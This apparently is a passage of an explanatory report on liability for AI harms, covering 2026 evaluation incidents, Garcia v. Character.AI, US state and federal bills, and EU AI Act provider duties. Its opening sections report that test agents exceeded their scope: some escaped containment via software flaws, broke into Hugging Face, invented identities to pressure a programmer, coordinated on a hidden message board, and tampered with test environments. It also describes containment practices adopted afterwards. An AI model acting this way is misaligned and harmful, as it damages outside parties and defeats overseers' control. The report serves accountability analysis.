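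The instructions listed the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not specify what the models could do on the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, a model invented identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

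AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. That was much faster than the response to Irregular's open connection, although AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed for the test. AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

Responsibility is easier to trace at AISI than at Irregular because someone at AISI chose to open the connection. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also said it had not previously seen a clear need to forbid misuse of the internet when testing models that developers had trained to behave well. AISI therefore relied on the developers' training, much as Anthropic relied on Irregular's network.

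AISI had also made set-up errors. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have led the models to look for a way around them. But in other runs, models broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. This breach, which prompted Anthropic's review, involved no contractor. OpenAI itself trained the models, built the test environment and received the alerts.

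In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) summarise a report they published through Princeton University. They count 64 days from the first warning to the day OpenAI found the last copy of a model still running. The table combines their timeline with details from OpenAI's technical report. An agent here is a copy of a model working on a task by itself.

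| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | A second alert revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, made partial fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
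| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it at the time |
| 19–21 July | A third alert led staff to link the agents to the break-in | Began stopping tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement |
| 23–29 July | One copy of a model was still active on 29 July | Shut down the research models on 23 July; stopped training and use on 25 July |

A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders identified it again on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July alert did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. Having one firm in charge of everything did not ensure that warnings reached the people who could act on them.

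### The dispute over "rogue" agents

OpenAI called the breach a warning that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Nguyen and colleagues object to this description, and to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from processes and decisions that people control. OpenAI's managers set the agents' goals, loosened the rules for some tests and decided when to restart them. If investigators begin by asking why the model misbehaved, the company can present the breach as new and unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues want them to begin with the test environment and the managers' decisions, especially now that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the incident.

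Nguyen and colleagues' best evidence is the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over one of its internal services, and three days later agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI would have difficulty passing Thompson's test of whether someone foresaw that such mistakes were probable. The events of 27 June are weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues describe the alert as "overridden", but OpenAI's staff investigated it before deciding that the test could continue. They also go too far in saying that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled, since the agents got past OpenAI's controls more than once.

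Studying the model's behaviour can add to the case against OpenAI rather than excuse the company. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by tampering with the test environment had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training, which OpenAI designed, had reinforced them.

Nguyen and colleagues are right, however, that the independent review left a gap. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, examined why the models had misbehaved, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions in the table.

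### The open connection and the pressure test

Anthropic and Irregular's failure partly resembles the negative pressure test at Macondo. In both cases, safety was about to depend on a single barrier, which was the cement in the well at Macondo and the isolation of the test network in the AI case. The firms went ahead believing the barrier was sound, though either of the two companies involved could have discovered that it was not.

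The comparison fails because the people involved knew different things. The men on the rig saw a bad reading and explained it away. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has described any test of the connection, so they apparently had no result to misinterpret. Their omission is more like BP's decision to skip the cement survey, although there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or Irregular considered checking the connection and decided against it.

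This difference affects how serious the fault was. Barbier found BP reckless over the pressure test partly because its employees knew about the conflicting readings. Failing to look is closer to negligence. No court has judged any of these AI firms, but on the public record, OpenAI's response to its alerts resembles the pressure test more closely than anything at Irregular. OpenAI's staff had seen the warnings and let the work go on. However, before restarting, they repaired the weaknesses they had found, whereas BP's well site leaders repaired nothing.

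The firms also had very different amounts of time to discover a fault. The rig exploded less than two hours after BP's well site leaders declared the test a success. Irregular's tests were open to the internet at various times over six months, so Anthropic and Irregular had many more chances to discover the fault. Because nobody died, they also had less reason to expect it to cause a disaster.

### What the laboratories now ask of contractors

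Anthropic admitted in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices:

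- Keep the test off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise is solvable.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

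These practices resemble the bridging documents that offshore operators agree with their contractors. By September Anthropic was describing the practices as requirements for partners. But they depend on Anthropic to enforce them, whereas offshore operators must also satisfy a regulator and independent auditors.

OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, decides when a test must stop and learns of incidents. It has given more detail about its internal rules, under which staff should now pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue, at least if the alert counted as severe.

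Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way of containing them, according to Semafor. It also promised to document each test's set-up with its customers, which would address the original misunderstanding. But it says some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. AISI will now require its staff to justify internet access each time and is building finer controls over what a model can reach.

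*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about how independent the evaluators are. A developer must now check the evaluator it hires to test its models, but closer supervision may make it harder to call the results independent. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but by early November it had not announced a publication date.

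## Character.AI and Google: how far US liability reaches up the chain

The organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 had no contract with the laboratories or their testing contractor, so they would have to seek compensation under general law. US courts have rarely ruled on which firms in an AI deployment chain can face such claims. One of the few rulings concerned a different kind of harm, the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let his mother's claims proceed against both Google and the start-up that made the app. The companies settled before trial.

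### Google's links to Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities, and characters that other users have made. Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in November 2021 to found its developer, Character Technologies. At Google they had developed a conversational model called LaMDA, which they wanted to release to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies.

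Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he took his own life moments after exchanging messages with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway's order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), therefore sets out Garcia's unproven allegations about Google.

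| Link | What Garcia alleged | When |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The model behind the app was invented and first built at Google | Before November 2021 |
| Computing power | Google's cloud business supplied the specialised chips that ran the model | From May 2023 |
| Investment | Google held a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares | Until August 2024 |
| Licence and staff | In a $2.7 billion deal, Google licensed the start-up's model, rehired the founders and took on other key employees | August 2024 |

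The $2.7 billion deal, the most striking link between the two companies, came more than five months after Sewell's death and could not have contributed to it. The deal also made Google a customer for the start-up's model rather than a supplier. So Garcia's case against Google as a supplier had to rest mainly on Google's technology and computing power.

### How the maker of a part becomes liable

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Conway first had to decide whether an app is a product, because courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. She held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for her complaints about the ideas in the conversations. The defendants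 also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech, which Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage.

A separate rule covers firms that make only part of a product. Suppose a factory sells brake cables to a bicycle company. If a cable snaps because the steel was bad, the factory is liable to the injured rider because its part was defective. If the cable was sound, the factory is liable only if the rider proves that it substantially participated in integrating the cable into the bicycle's design, that this integration made the bicycle defective, and that the defect caused the injury. If the bicycle company designed the brakes by itself, the factory is not liable for a flaw in their design.

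Conway first asked whether Google had supplied a component of the app. Google would not have qualified merely because Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which a court refused to treat drug companies as component suppliers merely because a generic manufacturer had copied their label. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.

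Conway then found that Google's cloud partnership with the start-up supported the claim that Google had participated substantially. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which Garcia said had led Sewell to read too much into its output. If Garcia proved all this, Google would be liable as a component maker.

The finding on participation is the weakest part of this reasoning. Conway relied on Garcia's allegation that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product", but a firm can supply something essential without helping to design what the customer makes with it. Conway herself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case did not consider this substantial participation, even though seats are at least as essential to a car as chips are to a chatbot. At a trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what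 Google's engineers had done for the app.

A Google spokesperson denied this, saying the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, said it was historic that a company could be liable as a component maker for supplying digital infrastructure.

### A general-purpose model as a component

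Google's history with Character.AI was unusually close. More often, a start-up pays to use a general-purpose model from a developer with which it has no other relationship. Suppose such a start-up builds a companion app, and a child who uses it comes to harm. The start-up had instructed the model to play a lover who never admits to being a machine, and it had not checked users' ages.

The developer might first argue that it sells access to a service rather than a part. If a court rejects that, it would then ask whether the model itself was defective. A model that encouraged self-harm in almost any app, whatever its instructions, could well be. But if the model behaves well elsewhere and the harm came from the start-up's instructions and the missing age check, the model was probably not defective. US law treats raw materials similarly, so clean sand is not defective just because a builder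 put too much of it in the concrete.

The victim would then have to show that the developer participated in the app's design. Providing only a standard service and instructions probably doesn't count as participation, but fine-tuning the model to play a romantic partner probably does. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by staying out of its customers' design decisions, even when its engineers know the most about how the model might fail.

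The doctrine also assumes that a maker no longer controls a part after selling it. The cable factory cannot change the cable in a bicycle a year later, but a model developer usually runs the model on computers it owns or rents and can update it at any time. A court can also apply these steps only if it can tell whose work caused the behaviour, which is difficult once a fine-tuner has altered the model.

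*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, draws more general principles from the law on components. It recommends considering each firm's expertise, the stage at which precautions would be most efficient, where the system is used, whether a supplier should have foreseen that use, and how much each firm contributed to the harm. These factors can favour holding different firms responsible. The developer of the companion app's model has more expertise and could easily foresee that someone would build such an app, but the start-up chose the character and could have checked ages more cheaply than anyone else.

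### What Google knew

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. To succeed, she had to show that Character.AI had done something wrong, and that Google actually knew about it and gave the company substantial help. Carelessly failing to notice the wrongdoing is not enough, nor is providing a routine business service.

Conway cited alleged internal reports and research at Google on the dangers of LaMDA as evidence of Google's knowledge, and again cited the cloud services as evidence of its help. In 2023 the Supreme Court had held that Twitter did not aid terrorism merely by letting Islamic State use its platform like everyone else. Conway thought Google's position was different because it had allegedly offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to the start-up's needs.

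The finding on knowledge might not have survived a closer look at the evidence. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that Conway could not yet consider what Google had done to correct the problems after 2021, or how the start-up had changed the technology. Google may have believed that its own corrections or the start-up's changes had dealt with the danger. Knowing that one model is risky is also different from knowing that another company has released a defective app.

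The ruling gives a company some reason not to study the dangers of its own models, since the research may later become evidence against it. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect company lawyers to push for less candour for this reason. They also note the counterargument that frequent warnings and efforts to protect users may help a company's defence. Ignorance would protect a company only against claims that require actual knowledge. A negligence claim can succeed if the company should have known of the danger.

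Conway let the negligence claims go ahead too. She held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and that they could control that risk. But she discussed the defendants together, and Google had not released the app. A trial would have had to determine how much control Google had over it.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good reason to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement also covered lawsuits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Dawn reported that the terms were secret.

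So no court decided whether the app contained anything of Google's, whether the model was defective, or how to divide the fault. Other plaintiffs can use Conway's order as a guide to writing a complaint against a supplier, but it does not bind other judges, and Conway was applying Florida law. The amounts are secret, so nobody outside the case knows how the companies split the payment.

The division could have mattered a great deal because Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the same app without taking on the lawsuits, and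 people with claims against the old company would generally have to seek payment from the money the sale raised.

Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bid for its app, brand and models was just over $32 million, and that Disney had offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, and that a Delaware court would consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. Both bids were small compared with Google's deal with the company two years earlier, which was worth $2.7 billion.

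When a start-up can't pay damages, its victims need a solvent defendant further up the chain. But Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so each defendant usually pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose Character.AI had gone bankrupt, and a Florida jury had awarded a family $50 million and put 80% of the fault on Character.AI and 20% on Google. Google would have owed $10 million, and the family would have had to pursue the bankrupt start-up for the other $40 million. Under joint and several liability, the family could have collected the full $50 million from Google.

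### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

A case in California seeks to hold a supplier liable on different legal grounds. Workday sells software that helps employers screen job applications, much like the recruitment firm in the hiring example. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it, and none hired him. He claims the software discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression.

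US discrimination laws apply mainly to employers, but they also cover employers' agents. Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that it could be liable as an agent, because employers had allegedly handed over to its software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and moving others forward. The seller of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria would not be an agent. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

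Lin worried that an employer might otherwise escape liability by delegating the decision. Her ruling adds a defendant without releasing the employer, much as offshore law keeps the operator responsible for work it hands to a contractor.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The decision was preliminary, and she can revisit it once there is more evidence. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and no court has yet found that it does.

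If such a vendor had rented a general-purpose model, the agency theory probably would not reach the model's developer. The employer hands part of its decision to the vendor and may not know the developer exists. An applicant suing the developer would have to show that the vendor had in turn handed that part of the decision to the developer, or find another kind of claim. The theory is also tied to discrimination law, so it would not have helped Garcia.

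### AB 316: a defence that California removed

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the companion app example, neither the model developer nor the start-up could avoid liability in a California court by arguing that the chatbot had acted on its own.

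Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other claim. The defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and present evidence that another firm was at fault. The developer could therefore blame the start-up's instructions to the model, and the start-up could blame how the developer trained it.

The law leaves the division of fault to California's ordinary rules. In most injury cases there, a victim can collect all economic losses, such as medical bills, from any defendant at fault, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. In a product liability claim, each firm that supplied the same defective product can be liable for all of the damages, including those for pain and suffering.

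AB 316 may also leave developers part of the old excuse, because they can still plead unforeseeability. A developer can no longer argue that its model acted autonomously, but it can argue, often from the same evidence, that no reasonable company could have predicted what the model would do. The law does not expressly mention firms that only supply computing power, so a court might have to decide whether such a firm had "used" the AI.

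### Where state laws put safety duties

AB 316 applies to lawsuits over harm that has already occurred. Several other state laws impose safety duties in advance, and most of the recent ones put those duties on the model developer.

| Law | Takes effect | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
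| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI Act | January 2027 | Developers and deployers of systems used in important decisions, such as hiring | Developers document the system for deployers; deployers notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review |

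Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026. The developer has to arrange the audit, though an evaluation contractor may carry it out. None of the four laws puts its main duties on a compute provider.

The first three laws deal with catastrophic risks from the largest models, and would do little about a small company with a badly designed companion app. California covers that case with SB 243, which has applied since January 2026. It requires firms that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. California therefore puts separate safety duties on the model developer and on the firm whose chatbot the child uses.

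Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach of SB 53, up to a maximum of $1 million. The victim of an AI accident cannot claim compensation under SB 53, although the published framework might help show in another lawsuit what the developer knew or had promised to do.

### The autumn 2026 dispute

Federal law has no equivalent of these duties, and the Trump administration has preferred to rely on lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Former White House AI adviser David Sacks also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has gone further, saying the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026,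 *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that did not comply. Nine days earlier Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had told a Senate hearing that current law does not require AI companies to report when somebody hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group uses them. The task force's warning may influence companies that want good relations with the government, but it does not have the force of a statute.

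Lawsuits also depend on a law that makes someone liable. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the developer or the user intended it. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted.

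Weil is more clearly right about crimes than about compensation. Negligence does not require intent, so a hacked company can argue that the developer should have contained its agents better. But no court has settled how careful a developer has to be. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial, and the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in may count as a purely financial loss. A company with a good argument that the developer was careless might therefore still recover little.

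The courts may soon have to decide some of this. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by the end of September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question. A court would have to separate the developer's fault from the customer's if a bank or airline had rented the agent, but not in a claim over the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI both trained and ran those agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. VandeHei and Allen predict that corporate users of agents will also face substantial penalties, and will then fight the developers over who should pay.

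### The Hawley–Murphy bill and Trahan's draft

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law to cover agents. It would make both an agent's operator (whoever runs it, usually a deployer) and its developer criminally and civilly liable. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different test for each. The operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

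Large developers already test how well their models can hack, so they could rarely deny knowing. Most cases against them would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. A developer would gain little by avoiding tests, because the "should have known" standard would still cover it. The bill is less clear about tests such as Irregular's, where a court would have to decide whether the laboratory or the contractor was operating the agent.

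Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in early October that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Senate Democrats released a framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan's draft resembles the Oil Pollution Act, under which the leaseholder pays for an underwater spill without proof of fault. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects that strict liability for AI could discourage companies from offering systems that do more good than harm.

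The proposals differ most clearly when everyone has been careful. Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly and adds good safeguards, and a bank then runs the model as an agent with no reason to expect trouble. The agent breaks into a hospital's computers anyway. Under the present hacking law, probably nobody is liable. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, probably nobody would be liable either, because the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the bank did not know. Under Trahan's draft, the developer would have to pay for the harm.

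So the Hawley–Murphy bill would fill only part of the gap Weil described. It would make a developer liable for carelessness even without intent to harm. The hospital would still bear its own losses when nobody had been careless. Trahan's draft would cover those losses, but it would make developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented at a reasonable cost.

Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill by 1 October, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), even though the administration also says it wants developers to be liable. Neither proposal had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January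 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

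## A fine-tuned model under EU law: when a customer becomes a provider

Since 2024, the European Union has had a law, the AI Act, that divides safety duties among the firms behind an AI product. The United States has no federal statute that does this. Under the Act, most of the duties fall on the "provider", the firm that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. A customer can also become a provider, sometimes without meaning to. Separate EU rules determine who pays for harm, and that firm is not always the provider.

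The recruitment firm's hiring tool, which it fine-tunes on old job applications and sells to a supermarket, shows how this works.

### What each firm has to do

The Act distinguishes a trained model from a system, which is the finished product that somebody uses. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, the recruitment firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket is the deployer. The Act has no separate role for a fine-tuner, but *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes one, alongside model providers, integrators and deployers.

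Under Article 53, the developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and show this to regulators on request. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. The list of required information for these firms is shorter and does not include the test results. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 53 does not require a developer to check whether its model ranks older applicants fairly.

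That job falls to the recruitment firm, because hiring tools are on the Act's list of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The firm could not easily avoid this duty by arguing that a manager makes the final decision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a tool that only finds relevant data for a human may be exempt, but one that makes a specific recommendation or evaluation is not.

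Article 16 sets out the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The recruitment firm must examine its training data for bias, test the tool's accuracy, write instructions for the supermarket, and design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The firm must also have a quality management system and register the tool in an EU database. Before selling the tool, the firm must assess whether the tool meets all the requirements. For hiring tools, the firm does this assessment itself, and no outside body has to accept the result. A British offshore duty holder, by contrast, cannot start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

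Under Article 26, the supermarket must follow the instructions, have trained people with real authority oversee the tool, and make sure that any data it feeds in is relevant. It must watch how the tool performs and, if the tool appears to be dangerous, stop using it and report the problem. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

Suppose the tool marks down applicants over 50 because most of the successful applicants in the recruitment firm's data were young. The firm should have found this when it examined the data, and the supermarket might notice the bias from the shortlists. If the bias came from the original model instead, the recruitment firm would still have to find it, but with less information about where to look.

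### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25 lists three things that turn a customer, or anyone else in the supply chain, into the provider of a high-risk system. The amended text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

| What the customer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The supermarket rebrands the hiring tool as its own |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The supermarket retrains the tool on its own staff records, in a way the recruitment firm had not planned for |
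| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The supermarket tells an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants |

The third is the easiest to do by accident. A personnel manager could paste fifty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five, and the supermarket might then have to meet every duty in Article 16. That depends partly on how the chatbot's maker described its product. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat the provider as intending those uses. In that case, the chatbot would already have been high-risk, and its maker would have been responsible for it as the provider.

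The second depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either alters the system's purpose or affects whether it still meets the requirements. Adjusting the cut-off score within the range the instructions allow would not qualify, but retraining could. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this question.

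When a company rebrands a system, the Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. The supermarket could apparently put its name on the tool and agree that the recruitment firm remains responsible for compliance. In offshore drilling, a contract can usually change only who pays, not who is responsible for compliance.

Once the supermarket becomes the provider of that system, the recruitment firm no longer is, though it remains the provider of the versions it sells to everyone else. Under the EU's offshore directive, by contrast, the operator keeps its duties whatever its contractors do. The difference is reasonable, because an oil company chooses and supervises its contractors, while a software seller may not know what a customer has done to its product. But under the AI rules, the duties can pass from a firm that understands the tool to one that does not.

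### What the suppliers must hand over

To make up for this, Article 25 requires the former provider to help the new one. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information on the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing. If the supermarket retrained the hiring tool, it could therefore ask the recruitment firm which groups of applicants the tool had scored badly.

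Under a large exception, a provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker can do so with a sentence in its terms of use. If the supermarket ranks applicants with the chatbot anyway, it takes on all the duties of a provider and has no right to the maker's help under this rule. The exception is fair to a maker whose customer has ignored a plain warning, but it would be less fair if makers routinely added the sentence while their sales staff tried to sell the chatbot to personnel departments.

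A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a component of it to sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of components by name, so the recruitment firm and the model developer would need such an agreement. This rule has no opt-out like the chatbot maker's. It exempts most free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. The Act does not explain how a developer that lets anyone download its model should reach an agreement with each firm that builds a hiring tool on it.

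The amendments also allow regulators to fine firms that break either rule, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a more lenient rule for smaller companies. The threat of a fine gives the recruitment firm some leverage over a much larger supplier, but the two firms have a duty to agree on what is "necessary" and must still negotiate what that means. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act.

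### The one-third threshold

The recruitment firm is the provider of an AI system. Fine-tuning might also make it the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the developer's duties under Article 53. The Act allows for this but does not specify how much fine-tuning it takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an answer that is not legally binding.

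A company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, the Commission checks whether the added training used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, times the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words it trains on. Suppose the developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

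6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the recruitment firm trains the model three times on 500,000 old applications of about 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 3 billion tokens. A second firm wants a model that is better at European languages, so it continues training the same original model on another 6 trillion tokens.

| | Recruitment firm | Language firm |
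|---|---|---|
| Added training | 3 billion tokens | 6 trillion tokens |
| Added computation | 1.26 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Share of the original effort | 0.02% | 40% |
| Provider of a new model? | No | Yes |

The recruitment firm is far below the threshold. To cross it at the same rate, the firm would need more than 830 million applications, well over the population of the EU.

The language firm does cross the threshold, but its new duties cover only what it changed. It must document its own training, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it generally also needs a representative there. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the original model. If the recruitment firm then builds its tool on the language firm's version, it should receive documentation from both the language firm and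 the original developer.

Many developers do not publish how much computation they used to train their models. If a fine-tuner cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission (2025) sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For the model in this example, the second figure would lower the threshold about 63-fold, from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A customer can therefore become a provider after much less training if the developer does not disclose its computation, though even this lower threshold is 26 times what the recruitment firm used.

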